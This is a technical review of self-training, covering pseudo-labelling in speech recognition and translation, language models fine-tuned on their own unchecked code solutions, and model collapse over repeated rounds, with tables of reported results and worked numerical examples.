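To see what the noise was doing, He and colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers below 100, using 250 human-labelled sums and 4,000 unlabelled ones. In one part of the number grid, accurate answers helped correct a bad one nearby, but elsewhere bad answers made neighbouring ones worse. The average error still fell from 7.6 to 6.2 after self-training and further training on the labelled sums, and to 4.5 when the training also swapped the order of the two inputs.

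Filtering the labels made almost no difference in translation. After three noisy rounds, the student scored 21.8 with every pseudo-translation and 21.6 when the early rounds used only the most confident ones. But when He and colleagues mixed human and pseudo-translations in a single training stage, filtering raised the score from 18.8 to 20.0. A final stage on human translations alone can probably repair much of the damage from bad labels. Noisy self-training helped even when the labels were poor, raising the English–Nepali score from a baseline of 4.8 to 6.5.

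### Speech, and help from a language model

Speech recognisers improved too, but some of the best-known gains relied on information from outside the recogniser. Kahn, Lee and Hannun (2019), in *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, trained a recogniser on 100 hours of transcribed audiobooks and had it label another 360 hours of clean recordings. They compared greedy labels with labels from a beam search in which a separate language model also scored each candidate. They measured word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

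| Labelling method | WER of the labels | Student's WER, clean speech | Student's WER, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-training | – | 14.0% | 37.0% |
| Greedy, recogniser alone | 14.5% | 12.3% | 33.4% |
| Beam search with language model | 12.2% | 9.7% | 29.8% |
| The same, with safeguards against faulty decoding | 8.3% | 9.6% | 28.9% |

All the student scores come from decoding without the language model. Greedy labels alone helped, but about 60% of the total improvement on clean speech required the language model and the better search. The language model had been trained on more than 800 million words from books, so it added outside information. Using such a model to choose among the recogniser's candidates is external selection, even if nobody discards a transcription. Kahn and colleagues also found that better language models produced better students.

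Filtering mattered more in speech recognition than in translation, especially for difficult audio. On clean speech, removing malformed transcriptions and the least confident tenth of the rest reduced errors by about 5% relative to no filtering. On a separate set of noisy recordings, the best filter removed 60% of the labels and reduced errors by 23%.

A speech recogniser can also improve a lot without using a language model to label the audio. In *Semi-supervised ASR by End-to-end Self-training*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2020) generated new greedy labels for each batch and included human-labelled speech in every update. The error rate on individual speech sounds fell from 16.8% to 11.5%. Generating the labels with a beam of 15 candidates lowered it only slightly more, to 11.3%. When the unlabelled audio was not distorted, the error rate was 12.8%.

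*Multiple-hypothesis RNN-T Loss for Unsupervised Fine-tuning and Self-training of Neural Transducer* (Do, Li and Doddipatla, 2022) reports that fine-tuning a speech recogniser on its own best transcriptions of the test audio reduced its word error rate on difficult speech from 22.9% to 22.6%. Adding transcriptions from a second model reduced it to 19.4%. The second model was slightly worse on that speech and differed only in its dropout rate, so the benefit probably came from its making different mistakes.

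### Why constant relabelling can collapse

Chen and colleagues started from a well-trained recogniser. Relabelling is less stable when the model starts out poor. Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022) found this in *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start* when they omitted the initial training on human labels alone. Their recogniser outputs a letter or a "blank" for each short slice of audio, and software then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks. If a blank is the most likely output slightly too often, greedy labels lose letters, and training on those labels makes blanks even more likely. Eventually every transcription is empty. The WER is then 100%, but the pseudo-labels can't correct the model because they match its empty output exactly.

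Berrebbi and colleagues therefore sampled a token for each slice. At T = 1, a letter with a 40% probability appears in 40% of the labels, even if a blank is more likely, so on average the labels don't sharpen the recogniser's distribution.

Each kind of label was tried in 12 runs, with 10 or 100 hours of transcribed speech. Three runs with greedy labels diverged, as did three with labels sampled at temperature T = 0.1, but none did at T = 1. But sampling at T = 1 produces noisier labels, and in one 10-hour setting its word error rate was 31.2%, compared with 21.4% for greedy labels. Starting at T = 1 and gradually lowering the temperature to 0.1 gave 20.1% with no diverged runs. When the unlabelled audio was given five times the weight, sampling kept training stable only if stored examples were also replaced at a rate that depended on how much their labels were changing.

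### Speech recognition since then

These experiments date from 2019 to 2022, and most of the recognisers started with little transcribed speech. Many projects now start from a large pretrained recogniser. OpenAI's *whisper large v3* trained on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours labelled by its predecessor, large-v2. It makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2, but it also takes more detailed audio input, which may explain part of the improvement.

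Recent projects often filter or correct the labels. *Continued Pretraining for Low-Resource Swahili ASR* (2026) keeps only segments with confidence above 75%. *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio* (2026) uses a language model to evaluate transcriptions. *ReHear* (2026) corrects transcriptions between rounds, using a language model that takes both the audio and the text as input.

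A recogniser's own labels are least useful when its errors are systematic. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) found that training Whisper on its own transcriptions gave no measurable improvement over training on broadcast subtitles. Whisper's transcriptions of Swiss German have characteristic patterns of tense, vocabulary and phrasing, and training on them reinforces these patterns. Distorting the audio would probably not help, because Whisper makes the same kind of error on similar recordings, so few of them have correct labels to learn from.

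### What carries over to language models

Confirmation bias affects language models too. If a model makes the same mistake on every version of a question, training has no correct answers to spread from one version to the others. Repeated greedy labelling is also a risk for language models, because the risk comes from sharpening, which isn't specific to speech.

The benefits of noise are harder to transfer to language models. Shifting an image slightly rarely changes what it shows, but changing one digit in an arithmetic problem usually changes the answer, which violates the separation assumption. Rewording the problem is safer. But a language model usually trains on exactly the prompt it answered, and large models often train without dropout. This set-up resembles the rows without noise in the translation table, where the pseudo-labels alone changed the score by at most 0.2 points.

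Unlabelled inputs probably also add less to a modern language model, which has already trained on a vast amount of text before it gets 10,000 new prompts. The translator built by He and colleagues had trained on 100,000 English sentences before it got 3.8 million more. It also trained on human translations again at the end, which raised its score from 16.6 to 19.3 in the best single-round run. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Lee and Liang include such a final stage.

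## Can a language model improve by training on its own unchecked answers?

The best evidence that a language model can improve by training on its own unchecked answers comes from simple self-distillation, a method Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026. In their main run, they trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Instruct on its own unchecked solutions to about 10,000 contest problems. The share of its attempts at LiveCodeBench v6 problems that were correct rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. LiveCodeBench runs each program against tests, so a program that only looks correct gets no credit.

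The share of problems solved at least once in five attempts (pass@5) rose even more, from 53.5% to 71.6%. Sharpening alone would be unlikely to do this, because although it can raise pass@1, it also makes the five attempts more alike. The gap between pass@1 and pass@5 widened from 11.1 to 16.3 points, so the attempts probably became more varied as well as more often correct.

### One recipe, six models

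Zhang and colleagues applied the recipe to four Qwen3 models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and chose separate decoding settings for each. They took the prompts from rStar-Coder, a public collection of programming problems. For the instruct models, they used a system message to request a Python solution in a code block.

| Model | Label temperature | Label truncation | Temperature after training | Product of the two | Temperature of untrained baseline |
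|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.76 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.44 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | none | 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.0 |

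All six models reportedly improved, but the Qwen thinking models gained much less than Qwen3-30B-Instruct. The table shows several possible reasons. The product of the two temperatures is only slightly above the thinking models' baseline, their top-p of 0.95 removes fewer tokens than the Instruct model's 0.8, and they trained for far fewer steps. A model that reasons at length can also notice and correct a mistake, so an unlucky token probably does less harm. Because all these differences occur together, the runs can't show which matters most.

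Both Qwen instruct models ended up sampling at a much higher effective temperature than before, while Llama ended up at a lower one. So "simple self-distillation" can flatten one model's output distribution and sharpen another's, and anyone using it has to find out which change a given model needs.

GPT-OSS's labels and untrained baseline were sampled without truncation, but the trained model was tested with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. Some of its gain may come from that change in decoding.

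### Why one temperature cannot suit a whole program

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the difference between two kinds of position in the text, locks and forks. A lock leaves the model almost no choice of next token, as when a Python loop needs a colon after `for i in range(n)`. The start of a solution is a fork, because the model could reasonably begin with a loop, a recursive function or a lookup table.

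A low temperature works better at locks because a program has so many of them. If a program has 200 locks and the model gets each one wrong one time in 200, it gets them all right only 37% of the time. Halving the error rate raises this to 61%. But a low temperature also makes the model choose the same branch at a fork almost every time, even when that branch fails. A higher temperature makes the model choose other branches more often, but it also brings back the errors at locks. The usual decoding software applies one temperature to the whole program, so whoever sets it has to compromise.

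Training on truncated labels eases the conflict over sampling temperature, because it removes unlikely tokens at locks, where only one token is right, and still leaves several tokens at forks, where more than one would work. The student can then be sampled at a higher temperature, which spreads its choices at forks without causing many more errors at locks.

Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct fit this account. After training, the highest-ranked tokens held more of the total probability. When Zhang and colleagues raised the evaluation temperature, it had little effect on the original model, because usually only about one token survived truncation at each position. In the trained model, more tokens survived and their probabilities became more even. The difference remained at positions where both models gave similar total probability to their top 20 tokens. These measurements don't establish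 that the change in the distribution fixed the programs.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) has since applied the same distinction to written-out reasoning, where words such as "but" and "maybe" can mark a change of direction.

The account explains the rise in pass@5 more easily than the rise in pass@1. Five varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one, even if no single attempt is more likely to be correct. Moving probability from one branch to another raises pass@1 only if the second branch leads to working programs more often. If the most probable branch is usually the best one, flattening the fork lowers pass@1, and the improvement has to come from the locks.

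### A toy model with sixteen tokens

Zhang and colleagues also built a toy model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, in which they could calculate the chance of success exactly. To succeed, the model has to pick a good opening, then pass one fork and three locks.

At the opening, the most likely token (32.9%) fails immediately, and two others (20.0% and 19.0%) each start a successful path. At the fork, the right token has a probability of 14.8% and a wrong one has 28.0%. At each lock, the right token has 75% and fifteen wrong ones share the rest. The labels come from sampling at temperature 0.9 with top-p 0.85, and the student fits them perfectly. It gives probability to only two tokens at each lock, with 94.8% on the right one, and to five tokens at the fork.

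The next step is to find the best decoding temperature for each model, with top-p fixed at 0.8. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

| | Original | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Best decoding temperature | 0.639 | 2.091 |
| Chooses a good opening | 46.9% | 60.2% |
| Chooses the right token at the fork | 17.8% | 22.9% |
| Passes all three locks | 100% | 100% |
| Succeeds | 8.32% | 13.77% |

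The locks show 100% because at these temperatures the right token alone reaches the 0.8 threshold, so top-p removes everything else. In the original model, top-p starts to keep a fifth token at the fork just above T = 0.64, and wrong tokens at the locks at about T = 0.9. At the student's best temperature, the original would succeed only 0.3% of the time. In the student, top-p removes all wrong tokens at the locks until about T = 2.09, by which point the four tokens it keeps at the fork are nearly equally likely.

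The toy experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but its design favours flattening. Only one token at the fork is right, and it isn't the most likely one. If the right token had ranked first at the opening and at the fork, greedy decoding would have succeeded every time and training could not have improved the result. The size of the gap also depends on the decoding threshold. The student stayed ahead at all six values of top-p from 0.65 to 0.90, but its lead ranged from 1.4 to 5.4 points, and the result above is the largest.

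The toy uses a labelling temperature slightly below 1, whereas the Qwen instruct models used 1.6, so training doesn't flatten the distribution in the toy. Truncation removes unlikely tokens, and the high decoding temperature then flattens what remains. Because the student fits its labels perfectly, the original model could reach 13.77% without any training if the software applied the labelling settings and then the decoding settings at each token.

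### Training on gibberish

Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved even when about 62% of the outputs it was trained on contained no extractable code. Zhang and colleagues sampled these outputs at T = 2 without truncation, in a stress test that addresses the possibility that the model simply learned from the good programs among its samples. In one example, a dozen lines of sensible Python turn into a jumble of several languages. Training on these outputs raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1% and pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%.

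The stress test kept every output, so the method can work without the light filter of the main experiment.

But the gain is a problem for the theory. Without truncation, a student that fits its labels perfectly is equivalent to the original model at another temperature. The trained model's best score was 48.1%, at an evaluation temperature of 0.9 with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. By the product rule, the untrained model should match that score at T = 1.8 with the same truncation. Yet its best score was 43.5% across the range of decoding settings that Zhang and colleagues tried.

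Perhaps they never tried the matching setting. They evaluated the stress-test model only at temperatures up to 1.5, and a search of the untrained model over the same range would miss 1.8. Such a high temperature may still be usable. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) tested models on maths and general-knowledge questions and found that some stay accurate as the temperature rises, while the accuracy of others collapses. In the fragile models, truncation delayed or prevented the collapse at temperatures up to 2.

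Still, a missed setting probably doesn't explain everything. Students trained on untruncated labels scored best when the product of the two temperatures was about 1.2. If they had fitted their labels perfectly, the untrained model would have matched them at T = 1.2, and a search up to 1.5 should have found that peak.

A likelier partial explanation is that the student was far from a perfect fit to its training data. Its final training loss was 11.29, while a model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.9. Most of the training text must therefore have been close to random, and the model could learn about programming mainly from the part of each answer before it became incoherent.

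An imperfect fit could even be better than a perfect one. Suppose token A has a probability of 60%, B has 30%, and 1,000 unlikely tokens share the remaining 10%. The model generates the labels at temperature T = 2, and one training step changes each token's score by the average of its target minus its current probability.

| | A | B | The 1,000 unlikely tokens together | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
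| Original model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Perfect fit to T = 2 | 7% | 5% | 88% | 1.4 |
| After one step | 51% | 34% | 15% | 1.5 |

The perfect fit shows why the samples were gibberish. At T = 2, a thousand unlikely tokens together easily outweigh two good ones. But each unlikely token gets a push of less than 0.001, while A and B get pushes of about −0.53 and −0.25. After one step, A and B are nearly as evenly matched as in the perfect fit, and the unlikely tokens have hardly changed.

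Decoding this partly trained student at T = 1 with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95 removes every unlikely token. The original model at T = 2 with the same truncation would still give those tokens about 8% of the probability. Stopping training early could therefore spread probability more evenly among the likely tokens at a fork while still removing the unlikely ones, which no single temperature does for the original model. In a real network the tokens share weights, so the unlikely ones might gain probability faster than they do here. Running the original model at T = 1.8 with the same truncation would help to test whether temperature explains the gain. A score near 48% would mean that it does, and a score near 43% would point to something that happens during training.

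Luck probably contributed to the 5.7-point gain too. Zhang and colleagues evaluated ten checkpoints at ten temperatures each, and 48.1% was the best of the 100 scores. Each score averages ten attempts at each of 131 problems, so its sampling noise has a standard deviation of at most about 1.4 points. If the 100 settings were independent and equally good, picking the best score could add up to about 3.5 points. The actual boost should be smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and many problems are always or never solved. Several neighbouring settings also came within a point or two of the best. Picking the best score could therefore account for part of the gain but is unlikely to account for all of it.

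Zhang and colleagues say that the gains in this test were largest on hard problems. That is clear for pass@5, which rose 13.8 points on hard problems and 5.1 on easy ones. Pass@1 rose by nearly the same amount on hard problems (7.3 points) as on easy ones (6.8), and by only 2.2 points on medium ones.

### How large is the main gain?

Sampling noise can't explain the main experiment's 12.9-point gain, which is equivalent to about 17 of the 131 problems. A bigger concern is that the temperatures were tuned on those same problems, so they may suit this set better than another.

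Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on LiveCodeBench v5, which has 374 problems from August 2024 to February 2025, and pass@1 rose by 8.5 points. This is probably the better estimate of the gain to expect on new contest problems, since the set is larger and they used it as a second check. But the older problems may leave a different amount of room for improvement, so the difference between 12.9 and 8.5 doesn't measure the effect of the search.

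Better decoding settings alone could also account for part of the gain on v6. The trained model still beats the untrained model's best result across the tested settings, 43.5%, by 11.8 points, but those tests did not include the two-stage decoding that reproduces the toy result. If two-stage decoding brought the untrained Qwen3-30B-Instruct close to 55%, the main benefit of simple self-distillation would be convenience, because ordinary software could get the same effect from the trained model with one set of settings.

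### Effects outside contest programming

Zhang and colleagues also tested five of the models on other tasks. AIME is a mathematics competition for school students, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. In CruxEval, the model predicts the input or output of a piece of code. MMLU covers general knowledge. Each entry gives the score before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HumanEval, Python | HumanEval, shell | CruxEval, input | CruxEval, output | MMLU |
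|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.7 → 0.3 | 2.0 → 0.3 | 65.2 → 67.1 | 25.3 → 29.1 | 33.9 → 38.8 | 5.9 → 10.1 | 68.4 → 68.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.3 → 55.0 | 44.6 → 43.3 | 87.8 → 88.4 | 47.5 → 31.7 | 85.5 → 86.8 | 77.6 → 77.6 | 70.6 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 85.0 → 84.3 | 76.7 → 77.7 | 86.0 → 87.2 | 41.1 → 38.6 | 43.0 → 52.4 | 39.5 → 49.6 | 68.7 → 68.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 77.3 → 78.9 | 58.5 → 58.1 | 95.1 → 94.5 | 51.3 → 50.6 | 90.3 → 91.6 | 82.9 → 81.1 | 80.2 → 80.1 |
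| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91.3 → 90.6 | 80.5 → 80.1 | 94.5 → 95.1 | 52.5 → 50.6 | 94.4 → 92.5 | 92.4 → 91.6 | 78.7 → 78.4 |

No score changed by more than 2 points for either 30B model, but the smaller models' scores changed more. Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost 6.3 points on AIME 2024 and 15.8 on shell scripts, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained about 10 points on both parts of CruxEval.

Llama almost stopped solving AIME problems. Zhang and colleagues read its answers and found that it often wrote a block of code without giving the number the question asked for. Llama may be no worse at mathematics than before, but after training only on programs, it began to answer other questions with programs too. The fixed-point argument concerns only the model's answers to the training prompts, so it does not rule out a change in how the model answers mathematics questions.

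A preference for Python might also explain the drop in Qwen3-4B-Instruct's shell scores. But Llama got better at shell scripts, so training on Python answers doesn't always lower shell scores. The obvious remedy would be to mix in the model's own answers to mathematics and chat prompts, as Thinking Machines did when it trained a model on internal documents.

### Tests by other groups

Apple has released one of the trained models, *SimpleSD-4B-instruct*, which it describes as a research checkpoint for reproducibility. Anyone can use it to check the trained model's scores. Testing whether the training works elsewhere requires new runs, and the independent runs described here each change an important part of the recipe.

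In *UniSD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested simple self-distillation as a baseline for their own methods. It had almost no overall effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older Qwen model, whose average over six benchmarks went from 67.9 to 67.3. The two programming scores rose by 1.6 and 0.6 points, and the graduate-level science score rose by 2.7. The tool-use score fell by 5.9 points, but the published scores are consistent with a test of 68 cases, where that drop would be only four cases.

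However, Jin and colleagues evaluated every model with greedy decoding. Neither temperature nor truncation changes which token is most likely, so a student that fitted its labels perfectly would give the same greedy answers as the original. Their test therefore can't detect a benefit that depends on sampling at a higher temperature. It does suggest that the training has little effect on a model's most likely tokens, and that the small effects can be either good or bad.

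Lee and Liang's unfiltered run, which used sampled answers, is a more direct challenge. Qwen3-4B fell below its starting score on both LiveCodeBench v5 and v6. Its labels were sampled at T = 0.8 and top-p 0.95, which sharpen the model's output distribution, whereas the Qwen3-4B models in the Apple experiments used labels sampled at T = 1.6 and 1.1. The lower temperature may explain the different result, but labels sampled at T = 0.8 don't always prevent improvement, since Llama improved with them.

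*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports a much worse failure. After one round of unfiltered training, Code Llama-7B, an older programming model from Meta, fell from 45.1% to 29.3% on HumanEval and from 23.8% to 3.3% on LiveCodeBench. Training only on programs that compiled reduced the HumanEval score even further, to 14.6%, so bad programs in the training data don't seem to be the main cause.

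The training loss in the unfiltered round was 0.11, so the model was giving the label tokens a typical probability of about 90%. Either the labels were very predictable from the start or the model had largely memorised them, and both would narrow what it writes. The stress test on Qwen3-30B-Instruct was almost the reverse. The loss was 11.29 and the labels were mostly useless, but the model improved. Across these two experiments, the readability of the training programs was a poor guide to whether the model would improve.

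Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, adapted simple self-distillation as a baseline for software agents, which fix bugs in real projects by reading files, editing them and running tests. They sampled at T = 1 with top-p 1, so the baseline lacks the temperature shift and truncation that are supposed to make the method work. At these settings, the average update is zero.

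Light and colleagues train on a different kind of unselected output. Qwen3.5-4B attempts a repair, is shown the result and then explains how the attempt went. The training loss covers only the explanation, and explanations are not filtered for correctness. After 20 updates, the model solved 49.2% of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 44.2%. The result was also 49.2% when they hid the final test verdict from the model. Using a fixed set of attempts and explanations from the original model, which is closer to a single round of self-training, gave 48.0%.

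The method still uses outside information. The explanations describe what happened when the agent ran real code, and Light and colleagues used test results to choose the training problems, keeping only those the model solved in one or two of three attempts. It is also unclear why the training works. The model writes each explanation and trains on it under the same prompt, so the average update would again be zero if the model sampled at T = 1 without truncation. But the entropy of the explanations fell during training, which looks more like sharpening than a fixed point. Light and colleagues suspect that the explanations became repetitive.

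## What happens when the training is repeated over many rounds?

In the Apple experiments, each model trained on its own answers once. If each round's model writes the training data for the next, two processes can make the outputs less varied. Random drift occurs because each round has a limited number of samples, even if the sampling is unbiased. Systematic sharpening occurs when every round uses greedy labels, a low temperature or truncation, all of which favor outputs the model already finds likely. Drawing more samples per round slows drift but not sharpening.

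### Random drift

Drift is easiest to calculate for a model that only counts how often each output occurs. In each round, it generates n outputs, and their frequencies become its new probabilities. If n is 1,000, an output with a probability of 0.001 has about a 37% chance of not appearing (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). If it doesn't appear, its new probability is zero, and the model can never produce it again.

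In the other 63% of cases, the output's average probability rises to about 0.0016, which exactly makes up for the losses. Riis (2026) proves in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that an output's expected frequency stays the same from round to round, while random variation around it builds up. But once an output's probability reaches zero, the model can't produce it again, so over many rounds the model loses more and more outputs.

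A simple measure of diversity is H, the chance that two draws from the model differ. After a round of training, each draw is a copy of one of the n samples. With probability 1/n, both draws copy the same sample and must be identical. Otherwise they copy two separate samples, which differ with the old probability H. Each round therefore multiplies H by (1 − 1/n) on average, and after t rounds

H after t rounds = H at the start × (1 − 1/n)^t.

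Diversity halves in about 7 rounds when n = 10 and in about 693 rounds when n = 1,000. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) takes this formula from population genetics, where it describes how small populations lose gene variants by chance.

Eventually only one output remains. According to Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, each output's chance of surviving equals its original probability. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. After enough rounds, 30% of training runs would end with a model that is always right, and 70% with a model that always gives the same wrong answer. Average accuracy across runs would still be 30%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the outcome of a single run matters more than this average, because nobody can afford to train a large language model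 many times.

### Sharpening compounds

In the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, H is 0.54. Ten rounds of drift with 1,000 samples each reduce H to 0.535 on average. Ten fully learned rounds at T = 0.8 reduce it to 0.003, even with unlimited samples. One such round raises the odds of A over B only from 2:1 to 2.4:1, but ten raise them to about 636:1.

Truncation also compounds when many tokens share the probability. If 100 tokens are equally likely, top-p at 0.95 keeps 95 of them. The next round keeps 91 of those, and after ten rounds 64 are left. The process stops at 19 tokens because each one then has more than 5% of the probability.

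Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on their own text for ten rounds. In each round, they replaced all the training data with 50,000 new passages, sampled at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95, and fine-tuned the original model on them. In LLaMA-2, the variety of the rarest quarter of sentence constructions fell to 32% of its initial level, while that of the most common quarter fell only to 88%. Rhetorical questions were among the first constructions to disappear. Irregular verbs also became regular, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third round.

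Some scores improved before they got worse. On COGS, which tests whether a model can handle new combinations of familiar words and structures, LLaMA-2's accuracy rose from 34% to 39% in three rounds, then fell to 21% by the tenth. The decline would not have appeared in a three-round experiment. A related measure, of how systematically sentence structure follows meaning, peaked at round 4 with a sampling temperature of 1.0. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 moved the peak to round 2, and cutting the data to 5,000 passages moved it to round 1 or 2.

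### How real models depart from the formula

Fine-tuning moves a model's probabilities only part of the way toward the frequencies in the data. If it moves them a tenth of the way, the random error in each round is a tenth as large and its variance a hundredth as large. With n samples per round, diversity then shrinks by 1/(100n) each round, so 10 samples cause as little drift as 1,000 do in the counting model. Riis derives the same rule for the case where each round replaces only part of a body of text.

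The right value of n is also unclear. A dataset with one answer to each of 10,000 prompts has n = 10,000 for general habits, such as how often programs use recursion, but n = 1 for any particular prompt. The counting model would lose all its variety on each prompt in one round. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so answers to similar prompts partly make up for having only one answer per prompt.

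This sharing can slow drift or speed it up. Gilestro found that two small sequence-generating networks lost diversity more slowly than the formula predicts, because they gave some probability to sequences they had never seen. Some of those sequences were wrong, so the slower loss was not entirely an improvement. An image network instead concentrated on its most common outputs and went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen rounds.

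The starting weights also affect how many rare words survive. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) first tested a model that predicts each word from counts of short word sequences. The share of rare words left in its training text stayed within 3 percentage points of the drift prediction at every round. Le then fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on text sampled at T = 1, replacing the data each round but always starting from the original weights. After ten rounds the text still contained 59% of its rare words, compared with a prediction of 33%, because the original weights kept supplying words that the training text had lost.

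If each round continues from the latest weights, that supply can run out. Le tested this on scientific abstracts, with 30% fresh human text in every round, and compared each model with one trained only on human text. The extra loss on rare words levelled off at about 0.48 per word with restarts, but without them it reached 0.83 and was still rising. Continuing from the latest weights worked better, however, when the training text contained facts about fictional people. With the same share of fresh text and facts that didn't change, accuracy was 65% without restarts and 19% with them, because a restart also discards the facts learned in earlier rounds.

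### Replacing data or accumulating it

In one of the two studies that started the debate about model collapse, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m repeatedly on text from the previous round's model. Rare outputs disappeared first, and repeated phrases appeared within ten rounds. Gilestro notes that keeping 10% of the original data left only minor damage. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists the three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues identified: limited samples, a model too simple to represent the data, and imperfect training, of which only the first is drift.

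Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) studied image generators and varied how much fresh real data entered each round. According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), they found that quality or diversity progressively declined when there was too little fresh data. They named this problem Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD), by analogy with mad cow disease. They also found that sampling in favour of high-quality images kept the images looking good but made diversity fall faster, as sharpening would.

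In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the damage depends on throwing the old data away. When they kept the real data and added each round's outputs to it, the error no longer grew without limit.

To see why in the counting model, suppose the first dataset has 10 real samples and every round adds 10 generated ones. The new samples make up half of the data after the first round, a third after the second and a quarter after the third, so each round changes the model less than the one before. On average, the model loses 1/40 of its remaining diversity in the first round, 1/90 in the second, 1/160 in the third and so on. These fractions have a finite sum, and the model keeps about 94% of its initial diversity on average, however many rounds follow. If each round replaced the data instead of adding to it, half of the diversity would be gone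 after seven rounds.

Accumulation doesn't stop sharpening in the same way. Suppose the real data contain A, B and C in the proportions 60, 30 and 10, and each round adds an equally large batch of greedy labels, all of them A. After ten rounds, the real data are one-eleventh of the total, A's share is 96%, and the model will hardly ever produce B or C. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result doesn't cover this case, because they used random sampling in all their experiments and left deterministic labels for future work.

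*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reports simulations in which training only on outputs from the last few models delayed total collapse but didn't prevent it.

A third option is to mix fresh human text into every round. Le compared the options using the word-counting model and Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Every round used 30,000 words and punctuation marks, except with the accumulated dataset. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

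| Training data in each round | Rare words left after 12 rounds | Perplexity on human text, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last model's output | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 1.3 times |
| Everything so far, accumulated | 100% | 1.3 times |

The 100% in the last row is guaranteed because the original text stays in the dataset. Perplexity is more informative, and it still rose by about a third.

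Gilestro calculates that the number of real samples matters more than their share of the training data. In the counting model, one real sample per round preserves about two-thirds of the source's diversity and ten preserve 95%, regardless of how many generated samples are used. But these figures measure overall diversity, which depends mostly on common outputs. Even with 10,000 real samples per round, an output that occurs once in 10,000 has only about a 63% chance of appearing among them in a given round.

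Whether accumulation prevents "collapse" depends partly on the definition. In the position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can look at the same results and disagree about whether a model has collapsed. Guo and colleagues count eight definitions of collapse in that paper. In the last row of Le's table, for example, perplexity got worse. This is a collapse if any lasting deterioration counts, but not if the error must grow without limit or rare words must vanish. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend stating which kind of damage a study measured.

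### Code models over five rounds

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, which reports the one-round failure described earlier, also tests four code models over five rounds. In each round, Song, Cai and Zhao generated new programs from a fixed set of prompts, chose 5,000 and fine-tuned the model for 3,000 steps. The new programs replaced the old ones. SantaCoder was trained only on code, while the training mixture for StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder also contained 20–30% natural-language text about code.

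They compared three ways of choosing the programs. With no gate, they used every program. An external gate kept programs that passed a fixed check, such as compiling, or being long enough and not too repetitive. A self-gate kept the quarter of the programs that the model scored highest, either by the probability it gave them or by whether it rated them "good" or "bad". The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on HumanEval+ and then on MBPP+, two sets of short programming tasks. For each type of gate, it shows the one with the best final HumanEval+ score.

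| Model | Before training | No gate | External gate | Self-gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

No run kept more than about 61% of its starting score. The gates often helped on HumanEval+, the test used to pick them for this table. On MBPP+, two of the four models did best with no gate.

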